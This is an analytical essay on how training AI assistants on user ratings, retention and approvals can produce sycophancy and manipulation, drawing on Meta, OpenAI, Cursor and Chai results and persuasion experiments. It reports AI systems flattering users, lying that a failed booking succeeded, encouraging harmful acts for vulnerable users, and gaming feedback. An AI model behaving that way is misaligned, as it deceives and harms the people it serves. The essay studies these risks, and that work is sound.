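| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
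| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant had become somewhat less helpful, scoring 0.25 below the baseline. The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so a percentage change in it means little. But the team trained the reward model that produces the score on pairs of replies, so a gap of 0.25 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 56% that the baseline's reply is the preferred one.

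Each version answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Under the sample-size rule, detecting a 28% rise from a base of 0.1% takes about 200,000 replies per group, so the test was easily large enough. Detecting the 9.7% rise takes about 1.7 million replies per group. With a million, the test had a slightly better than even chance of detecting it, and the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.034).

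The calculation also assumes that replies are independent, but someone who leaves one heart will probably leave others. If this halved the effective number of replies, the 9.7% rise would no longer be significant, while the 28% rise would still be about four standard errors from zero.

The heavier weighting produced about one extra heart per 3,600 replies. Nobody could notice that in a single conversation, and many users never leave a heart. To this extent, the advantage of volume carries over from recommenders to assistants.

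### How a reward model makes up for rare ratings

An assistant learning directly from hearts left by users would get almost no information from each reply. Meta's training used about 1.3 million examples, in roughly 10,000 steps of 128. Users would have left about 1,300 hearts on that many replies, whereas the reward models scored every draft.

The word "bye" shows how a reward model can pick up a pattern from rare ratings when the dataset is large. In Meta's training data, replies containing the word were twice as likely as average to have a heart. Suppose 0.72% of all replies contained it, as in the baseline version. A random sample of a million replies would have about 1,000 hearts, with 14 on replies containing "bye" instead of the 7 expected if the word made no difference. That gap is 2.7 standard deviations, which is hard to tell from chance when thousands of other words could show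 a similar gap. Meta's set had 100,000 hearts, so about 1,440 would be on replies with "bye" instead of 720, a gap of 27 standard deviations.

The pattern was real, but the reward model could not identify its cause. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so a chat that is ending happily tends to produce both a farewell and a heart. Training on the model's predictions therefore made the assistant say goodbye too early. In one example, it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the heaviest weighting replied "Bye!" each time. Farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" became noticeably common, and both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is the same confounding described earlier for recommenders, and more logs would not have removed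 it.

Even so, farewells can't explain most of the extra hearts. Hearts rose by 28%, but if "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, raising its frequency from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the rise to a more cheerful tone. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

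Hearts also lack a comparison. Annotators usually see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, which isolates the effect of the reply. A heart could be a response to the last reply, an earlier one or the user's good mood. To test how much this matters, the team took a public dataset of paired replies, discarded one reply from each pair, and trained a reward model on the remaining replies, each labeled good or bad. Its accuracy at picking the better of two replies was only about 3% lower than with full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging for training on user ratings, but every reply in that dataset had a label, whereas 99.9% of users leave no heart, including some who liked the reply.

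### Behaviour the assistant already has

The simulated recommenders described earlier had to learn by trial and error which posts would change their users. An assistant starts from a language model that has already learned flattery, reassurance and persuasion from human writing, so training on ratings only has to make these more frequent.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. In an idealised version of the training, each possible reply *y* to a prompt ends up with a probability

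new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*),

where *r* is the reward model's score for the reply and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose the assistant agrees with a certain mistake in 20% of its replies, and agreeing replies score one point higher than corrections. With *β* = 1, the share of agreeing replies rises to 40%, and with *β* = 3 it rises to 83%.

Meta's method of taking the best of four drafts has a similar effect. If each draft has a 20% chance of flattering the user and the reward model always scores flattering drafts higher, the chosen draft will be flattering 59% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the four drafts is flattering.

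The formula multiplies how often the assistant already shows a behaviour, so a very rare behaviour gains little. If the assistant agreed with the mistake in only 0.01% of replies, the same training with *β* = 3 would raise this to 0.2%. Three such rounds would raise it to about 45%, but a real training run can only reward behaviour that the assistant produces. The first few drafts will include flattery, but almost certainly not a months-long plan to change one user's politics.

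### Why ratings favour agreement

Sycophancy became a recognised problem before companies were known to train on users' own ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from which paid crowd-workers had picked the better one. GPT-4 labelled the pairs for 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply the workers picked, although being truthful also made a reply more likely to be picked.

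No single feature changed the chance that a worker would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, but an effect of that size is large by the standards of recommender systems. If agreement changed the chance by 5 points, about 800 comparisons would be enough to detect this, while detecting the effect of the hypothetical item B on one later click took 76 million users per group. The effect of agreement is easier to detect because a rater reacts to it immediately. An assistant can therefore learn sycophancy from ratings without having to detect tiny effects.

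The effect of training was less consistent. When Sharma and colleagues picked the best of up to 32 replies using the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2, two forms of sycophancy decreased. Some forms increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but they were already present when it began, so earlier stages of training had contributed.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring reply made an assistant more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, so the overall result depends on the mix of questions.

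They also conjecture that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person holds any mistaken belief the prompt expresses, while a crowd-worker reading someone else's conversation may not share it. If they are right, collecting ratings from users instead of annotators would make sycophancy worse, but they did not test this.

Sycophancy remains most common on subjects where people have the most at stake emotionally. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic on conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures don't show how much of this sycophancy comes from training on user ratings. Relationship support was also among the uses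 where training at Meta most increased heart reactions from users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a widely used product is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

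In its longer account, published in May, OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

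OpenAI's explanation that a new reward disturbed the balance between existing ones is plausible, and it fits Meta's finding that giving hearts more weight lowers the helpfulness score. But OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no comparison with an otherwise identical update that left out the thumbs data.

OpenAI had a second chance to catch the problem before launch, when it gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal evaluation for sycophancy, and it decided to launch because of the users' reactions. A larger A/B test would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked being flattered.

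User feedback favoured sycophancy twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to launch. Both times it measured people's short-term reactions to the assistant. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release because the replies were obviously bad. A gradual change in users would have been much harder to notice if the style of the replies had stayed the same.

### Replies that nobody has rated

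A video in a feed may have thousands of viewers, whose reactions the platform can average, but an assistant usually writes a given reply only once, for one person. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and parts of words allows 10²⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50, while a ten-place feed can be filled from a hundred videos in about 10²⁰ ways. The reward model therefore has to score almost every reply by its resemblance to replies that people have rated, and its scores become less reliable as training produces replies unlike any of those.

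Another team at Meta ran into this problem with the company's social chatbots, which play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind them. The main reward came from annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies. In week-long A/B tests after the public launch, seven of eight new versions increased engagement.

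Version 12 was the exception. A reward model based on conversations with real users scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest win rate the team had seen. A reward model based on conversations with internal testers did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, people who used the chatbots used them 2.9% less. Training had produced replies that scored well with one reward model but did not appeal to people. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

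The reward models also went out of date. On interactive chats that annotators rated later, the models picked the preferred reply only 50% to 55% of the time, which is close to guessing. After the team added these chats to the training data, accuracy on them rose to between 61% and 67%. A reward model this unreliable about single replies can still rank whole versions of an assistant correctly. Many of its errors cancel out over thousands of prompts, unless training has selected the replies with the largest errors.

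Some changes in a trained assistant have causes other than ratings. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the chatbot's tendency to copy the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

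### Raters who choose themselves

A recommender system can record a viewing time for almost everyone who watches a video, but an assistant gets ratings only from users who choose to give them. Suppose 1% of users leave a heart on 5% of replies, and everyone else leaves one on 0.05%. On average, 0.1% of replies get a heart, as at Meta AI, but half the hearts come from that 1% of users. A reward model that learned from these hearts would give their tastes as much weight as everyone else's combined. Collecting ten times as many hearts would not change the proportions.

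People also choose when to rate. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several reactions, including thumbs up and whether a user continues the conversation within ten minutes, and found several biases in them:

- Users often give no thumbs up to a clarifying question and then give one to the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
- Thumbs up are common at the end of a conversation, when people and chatbots exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictions favour flattery.
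- Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative ratings from others, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the topic without judging the reply.
- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already was earlier in the conversation.

For these reasons, and because version 12 had failed, the team decided not to use predicted reactions as a reward in reinforcement learning. It used them only as extra scores when selecting examples for an earlier stage of training. Han and colleagues, another team at the same company, had let an assistant learn directly from predicted reactions, accepting similar biases and limiting them with a low weight.

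Assistants trained on user ratings ask fewer clarifying questions because of a small failure of credit assignment. A good question leads to a better answer two messages later, but the user gives the thumbs up to the answer. If it is hard to credit a question for an answer two messages later, it will be even harder to credit a reply for a change in the user a month later.

### Coding tools with frequent feedback

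Some assistants get feedback nearly as often as recommenders do. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model behind these suggestions handles over 400 million requests a day. Users' reactions serve as the reward, so Cursor doesn't need a separate reward model.

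In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. The model should therefore show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The company collects data on each new version and updates it again within about two hours.

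The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, but programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which spares programmers a distraction and doesn't involve changing what they want.

Cursor has extended the method to Composer, an assistant that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours, each trained on billions of words and word-parts from real use. They describe the training signal as noisy even with this much data, and say that progress requires large batches. In an A/B test, 2.28% more of the assistant's edits stayed in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Replies also came 10.3% faster,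 which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

Composer also learned to avoid bad ratings. The company discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Meta's assistant, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions. In both cases, the number of questions depended on how they affected the reward rather than on how useful they were.

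Live training of this kind removes one obstacle to learned influence, the fixed reward model. Composer's rewards come from its current users, so a change in those users could raise its rewards. But users usually react within an hour of an edit, and the reward is assigned to that edit. Programmers can also judge fairly reliably whether the assistant has helped by checking whether the code works.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

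The strongest evidence that ratings can teach an assistant to manipulate people comes from experiments with simulated users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training a small model, Llama 3 8B, in four situations: therapy-style conversations, booking tickets, advice on risky choices, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies.

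The assistant had been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases. Within a few rounds of training on the simulated ratings, it was encouraging drug use and theft in the therapy conversations when the user wanted to hear that. When the booking tool failed, the assistant claimed the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly.

In a further experiment on the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The background information described the 2% as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to give these users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

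The assistant could learn to treat vulnerable users differently without the word "gullible". It learned even faster in a version where half the users were vulnerable and the only clue was whether they liked red or blue. When the users' opening messages gave no clue, it inferred something from the conversation itself, and behaved harmfully with 75% of vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

The simulated ratings were far cleaner than real ones. The rating model rated every reply by assigning a probability to each score from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the average, which removes the chance variation in a single rating. To imitate thumbs up and thumbs down, they selected the best and worst sixteenth of the conversations, because language models were bad at following instructions to rate only occasionally. In most runs they sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round, which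 gave ten clear positive examples and ten clear negative ones. At Meta's rate, 160 replies per round would get about one heart every six rounds.

As a rough calculation, suppose a harmful reply doubles the chance of a heart from a vulnerable user, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Under the sample-size rule, detecting this takes about 16,000 harmful and 16,000 harmless replies to vulnerable users. If these users are 2% of the population and the system can recognise them, it needs about 800,000 replies of each kind across all users. If it can't recognise them, it has to detect an average effect of 0.002 percentage points, which takes about 40 million replies of each kind. It would then probably learn to avoid harmful replies, because the other 98% of users would dislike them.

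The assistant must also write the harmful replies before users can rate them. If safety training has made them as rare as one in 10,000, collecting 16,000 of them takes 160 million replies to vulnerable users, or 8 billion replies in all. That is 16 replies for each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025, so the largest companies could collect enough. A reward model might need less data, since it could generalise from milder replies, which are much more common. But noise that barely existed in the simulation would be a serious obstacle for a small company and slow down a large one.

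The researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, and they aimed to find out whether such behaviour can emerge rather than how often it does. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to prevent it. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

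### Pleasing users and changing them

Training on user ratings could teach an assistant to please users as they are, which raises the rating of its current reply, or to change users so that they rate its later replies higher. The claim about recommenders is that they learn to change users, but nearly all the evidence from real assistants is about learning to please them.

Meta's heart training could reward only a reply's immediate effect on the user, because the training was myopic and its reward model was fixed. If a month of affectionate replies made someone more generous with hearts, the later replies would get the credit. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, the system didn't exploit lasting influence, because the same logs and reward model would have produced the same assistant even if its replies had no lasting effect on anyone.

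Repeating the process with new ratings doesn't by itself change this. Nie and colleagues repeated it over many rounds, each using recent conversations. If the chatbots had made some people fonder of flattery, a later reward model would have learned to predict those people's reactions, and the next version of the chatbot would have flattered them more. That version would have adapted to the change without being rewarded for causing it, as a myopic recommender does.

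An assistant can influence a user before they rate its reply, for example by persuading them that a wrong answer is right, and then get a good rating for it. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing defence of a misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the defence above a correction with an explanation 45% of the time. The lie in the simulated booking task also worked by giving the user a false belief. The objection about weak signals mostly doesn't apply to this kind of influence, because the effect on the rating is immediate and may be large.

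The simulated conversations about risky choices come closer to changing the user. In these, the assistant advised users who were unsure whether to try something, such as gambling. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give a higher rating on the next turn. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Training therefore rewarded the assistant for changing what users did, but only one turn ahead. When the researchers extended the horizon to up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. They classify the behaviour they found as gaming users' feedback, and reserve stronger terms for deeper, lasting changes in a person's preferences or values.

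Meta could look for lasting changes in users with the first design that Google used for advertisements. It would switch users of the heart-trained assistant to the baseline after three months, then compare how often they and a control group leave hearts. Detecting a 10% difference would take 1.6 million replies per group, slightly more than in the test Meta has already run. A positive result would show that the assistant had changed people, but not that its training had selected for the change.

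## Retention, memory and repeated persuasion in assistants

Meta's training on heart reactions counted only the reaction to a single reply. Training could reward an assistant for lasting changes in its users if the reward also covered later conversations with the same people, as some recommenders' rewards cover later sessions.

### Three horizons for a reward

A developer can score an assistant on the reaction to one reply, the outcome of one conversation, or many conversations with the same user.

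| Horizon | What counts towards the reward | Influence that training could favour |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | The user's reaction to it | Flattery, or a convincing defence of a wrong answer |
| One conversation | Everything up to the last message | Talking someone into a purchase, or keeping a chat going |
| Many conversations | Later ratings and return visits | Habits, reliance on the assistant, and tastes that are easier to satisfy |

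If the reward covers only a single conversation, training can't reinforce an assistant for changing users in ways that show only in later conversations. Retraining on new ratings only adapts the assistant to users who have already changed. A company can still select for such changes through its launch decisions if it gives two versions of the assistant to different users for several weeks and keeps the one whose users come back more often or leave better ratings.

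With a long horizon, it also matters whether the reward is a total or an average. Suppose someone asks for help with an awkward email. The assistant can teach the person to write it, which gets a good rating 60% of the time, or write it and offer to handle all such emails in future, which gets one 58% of the time. People who are taught come back for 20 more conversations that month, and people who get the offer come back for 22. Each later conversation has a 60% chance of a good rating. On average, the offer therefore produces more good ratings in total (about 13.8 against 12.6), but teaching has a slightly higher average rating per conversation.

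Over the month, teaching earns 0.60 + 20 × 0.60 = 12.6 good ratings, and taking over earns 0.58 + 22 × 0.60 = 13.8. A reward based on the total therefore favours taking over. A reward based on the average rating per conversation slightly favours teaching, by 60.0% to 59.9%, even though it covers the same month. Using the average removes the reward for extra visits, but the assistant would still be rewarded for making people easier to please.

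Assistants also provide fewer chances than feeds to observe a lasting change. A feed can show someone a thousand videos in a few days, but a company learns only once a day whether a user has returned. Suppose half of users return on any given day, and one reply permanently raises that chance by 0.01 percentage points. If the company compares each person's 30 days after the reply with the 30 days before, the sample-size rule requires about 27 million users per group. The hypothetical item B, with an effect of the same size on clicks, needed about 150,000. The practical solution, as with feeds, is to change every reply in the same way and measure the combined effect.

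### Chai's experiment on engagement and retention

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the chatbot company Chai Research used implicit feedback to make people chat for longer and return more often. The company's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The underlying model, GPT-J, had 6 billion parameters and was far weaker than current assistants.

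The company took 50 million partial conversations from its logs. For each reply, the logs recorded how many more messages the user sent and whether the user pressed a retry button to get a different reply. The app also asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and the logs included any ratings they gave. The team trained small reward models to predict these reactions. For each message, the chatbot wrote four drafts, and the app showed the one that scored highest under a reward model. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same.

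A single label of this kind is weak evidence about a reply, since people often stop chatting for unrelated reasons. But each tenfold increase in the number of labelled replies used to train the reward model added about 11 percentage points to the gain in average conversation length, which reached about 50% with 24 million replies. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points. This supports the claim that a system can learn from very noisy signals if it has enough of them.

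The reward measured only short-term engagement. The team counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. Setting *K* to 2 worked better than 1, but 4 and 8 brought no further improvement.

The team then gave new users one of three reward models, or none, and followed them for 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Retention on day 30 |
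|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. The reported margins are about ±4.5 points. If these are standard errors, the gap between the retention gains of 12.1% and 30.3% is nearly three standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. The paper's abstract links a rise of up to 70% in conversation length to a rise of over 30% in retention, but the version with that retention gain lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Conversation length was a poor proxy for return visits, and this may be because a chatbot that keeps prompting people can prolong a conversation without making them want to come back.

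Chai's usual procedure could easily have missed this. It first measured conversation length for about twelve hours, and tested retention only if a reward model beat the previous best. A model that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would probably have failed the first stage. The company screened this way because measuring retention requires keeping the same people on the same chatbot for a month, with at least 10,000 in each group.

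Chai's effects are much larger than is usual for recommenders. If 10% of its new users were still active on day 30, a test would need about 1,600 users per group to detect a 30% rise. Detecting a 0.1% rise, like those at Pinterest, would take 144 million per group. Chai had much more room for improvement because it was comparing the best of four drafts with a weak model's first draft.

Chai used retention only to compare finished systems. Irvine and colleagues trained their reward models to predict users' immediate reactions, and people came back more often as a result. This could happen without any change in what users wanted, since people return to a chatbot that writes better replies. To test for such a change, Chai would have needed a post-period like the one in Google's ad experiments.

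### What companies say about engagement

In August 2025, three months after its longer account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. OpenAI wrote that success means users finish what they came to do, not that they spend a long time in the app or click a lot, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI also pays attention to "whether you return daily, weekly, or monthly", because it considers this evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

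That makes retention one of the company's measures of success. The statement doesn't specify whether return visits affect training, launch decisions or only internal reports. Rewarding return visits would give training a long horizon, while a graph that managers check each month would create much weaker selection.

Return visits are often good evidence that an assistant is useful, but they can also reflect dependence. Someone who gets a clear explanation of their lab results will probably bring the next set, while someone who can no longer make a decision without asking ChatGPT returns every day. A count of return visits does not show why either person came back. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency, though it calls such cases rare.

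In the same statement, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions and promised that ChatGPT would help people think through decisions such as whether to leave a partner, instead of deciding for them. More than 90 physicians helped write rubrics, or scoring guides, for judging long conversations. If an assistant is rewarded according to such a rubric instead of user feedback, it can't raise its score by making the user easier to please, but it can still exploit mistakes in the rubric.

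A business that sells subscriptions has less reason to want long sessions than one that sells advertisements, but more reason to care about retention. OpenAI hopes that people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe "for the long haul". Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects Muse, Meta's personal agent, to earn more per user than the company's apps.

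Meta also has a financial reason to be careful. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 American states about the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). A company that expects to pay for harm has an incentive to measure it, but engineers can learn little from a settlement years later about which version of a product caused the problem.

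### Memory and persistent agents

A company can measure retention for any assistant whose users log in, even if the assistant has no memory. Memory lets the assistant use what happened in one conversation to decide what to do in the next. Without it, an assistant can still flatter a person every day, but it can't build on an argument that worked last week.

Some assistants now also act between conversations. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time, and compares them with Muse. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching an internet bill, which it continues after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). These products are spreading quickly. OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription worldwide in December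 2026, and Veiga reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October, two months after its launch.

An agent that makes suggestions unprompted has more chances to influence the user and gets more feedback. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television the user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Each approval or refusal could serve as a training signal, much as accepted suggestions do at Cursor.

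If a developer trained an agent on approvals with a short horizon, the agent would learn to make suggestions that people accept, either because the suggestions are good or because it presents them persuasively. Training with a horizon of several months could also favour a lasting change in the user. People who have accepted fifty sensible suggestions may stop checking the next one, so the agent can raise its later approvals by first earning trust. A good human assistant also earns trust this way. Whether it harms anyone depends on what the agent suggests once people have stopped checking.

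Memory makes such changes harder to measure. If people's ratings rise over six months, the assistant may have changed the people, or it may simply have learned that they like short answers and have two children. To use Google's design, a company would have to randomly assign users to two different assistants for six months, then switch everyone to the same new assistant with no memory of them. Both groups would probably be annoyed at having to explain themselves again, but this would affect the comparison only if one group had come to depend more on its assistant's memory.

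### One openly persuasive conversation

Retention and approvals measure behavior. The best evidence on how much an assistant influences opinions comes from experiments in which researchers told a model to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations.

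In the experiments on opinions, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a person or a model. The median conversation took 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's position |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
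| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, had prepared for about eight hours, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its claims fell to about 12 per conversation and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

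These effects are large enough to detect with small groups. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points after adjustment for their starting views, the sample-size rule gives about 60 people per group to detect a shift of 13 points. A company with a few thousand users could run that test in a day.

Most of the change in opinion fades over the following months. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again 5 to 10 months later, 2,782 of them rated the same policies. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). In an earlier experiment with GPT-4o, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The two results come from different models and issues, but they suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more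 slowly.

Only the part of a persuasive effect that lasts could influence a reward that arrives months later. Detecting an effect of 1.9 points instead of 12.9 takes about 46 times as many people, but a large company could still easily include that many.

A persistent agent could also repeat the conversation. Suppose each conversation moves a person by 13 points, and 40% of any change remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total change just after each one would approach 13/(1 − 0.4), or about 22 points. This is probably too high, because an agent runs out of new arguments and people who already agree have less room to move. Still, the effects of repeated conversations can accumulate even if each effect fades quickly.

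### Eight weeks of covert argument

The influence people fear from a commercial assistant is usually less obvious than a 14-minute debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something much closer to what people fear by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

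Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert effect may be zero. If the three groups were equal in size, and people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be about 0.026. The estimate would then be 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the true effect could plausibly be as large as 0.085, which is still less than a quarter of the effect of the open conversation.

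One likely reason for the gap is that most people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If only 9% of users ever raised the subject, and the covert arguments worked as well on them as the open conversation did, the average effect across the whole group would be about 0.03. So the experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion in ordinary use has little effect on a topic like this one, but weaker evidence that people resist covert arguments when they encounter them.

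Openness itself doesn't seem to make an argument more persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on belief in conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Removing the AI's instruction to persuade also made no detectable difference, as long as it still gave relevant facts and counterarguments; belief fell by 11.6 points on average in that version. The AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned argument. An open conversation probably works well because it lasts a quarter of an hour, stays on one subject and is full of facts.

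The timing may also exaggerate the difference, because a survey taken soon after the open conversation would include the part of the effect that fades. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, the 21 points would shrink to about 8. If 14% remained after most of a year, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, they would shrink to about 3. Both figures are still larger than 1 point.

These results help to explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no real-world evidence of the strong persuasion seen in experiments. Paid participants sit through a debate they would never have started themselves. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. This applies less to an assistant that people already consult every day, but Velez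 and colleagues' participants also used a chatbot for eight weeks. Having someone's attention for other purposes evidently isn't enough. The assistant also has to bring up the subject, and once it does so repeatedly, the persuasion is no longer very covert.

### Which effects are tiny

The argument from recommenders starts from the premise that each interaction has a tiny effect. Velez and colleagues' results show that this holds for only one of two kinds of influence. The table applies the sample-size rule to their estimates, without adjusting for people's earlier answers.

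| Influence | Average shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | About 120 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | About 14,000 |
| One day of covert argument, if each day contributed equally | 0.0006 | About 43 million |

Open persuasion produces a strong signal, so the comparison with feeds isn't needed to explain how an assistant could learn it. The signal from covert, gradual influence was weak, as the argument describes, even though the researchers had instructed the chatbot to exert that influence. An assistant that had to discover the same behaviour through training would face a much harder problem. However, Velez and colleagues chose the subject in advance, and a system that could try any subject might find ones that come up more often or on which people are easier to influence.

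Neither they nor Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on the change in people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* comes closer. According to Simon, the study had 42,000 participants and 19 models, and training a model to be more persuasive made a bigger difference than using a larger one. So training can improve persuasion within a conversation when that is the target. Training on ratings or retention might not do the same, because those rewards depend on opinions only if people with certain opinions give better ratings or come back more.

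Actions are different because companies record many of them automatically. In Hackenburg and colleagues' last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

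An agent rewarded for donations or sales wouldn't need a long horizon to learn this, because the reward would arrive within the conversation. The effect is also large enough to detect with a modest number of people. Dots can already make purchases, although users in the United States have to approve them, as Keverenge reports. A developer that rewarded its agent for completed purchases would be training it to sell, and memory would let the agent store information about each customer.

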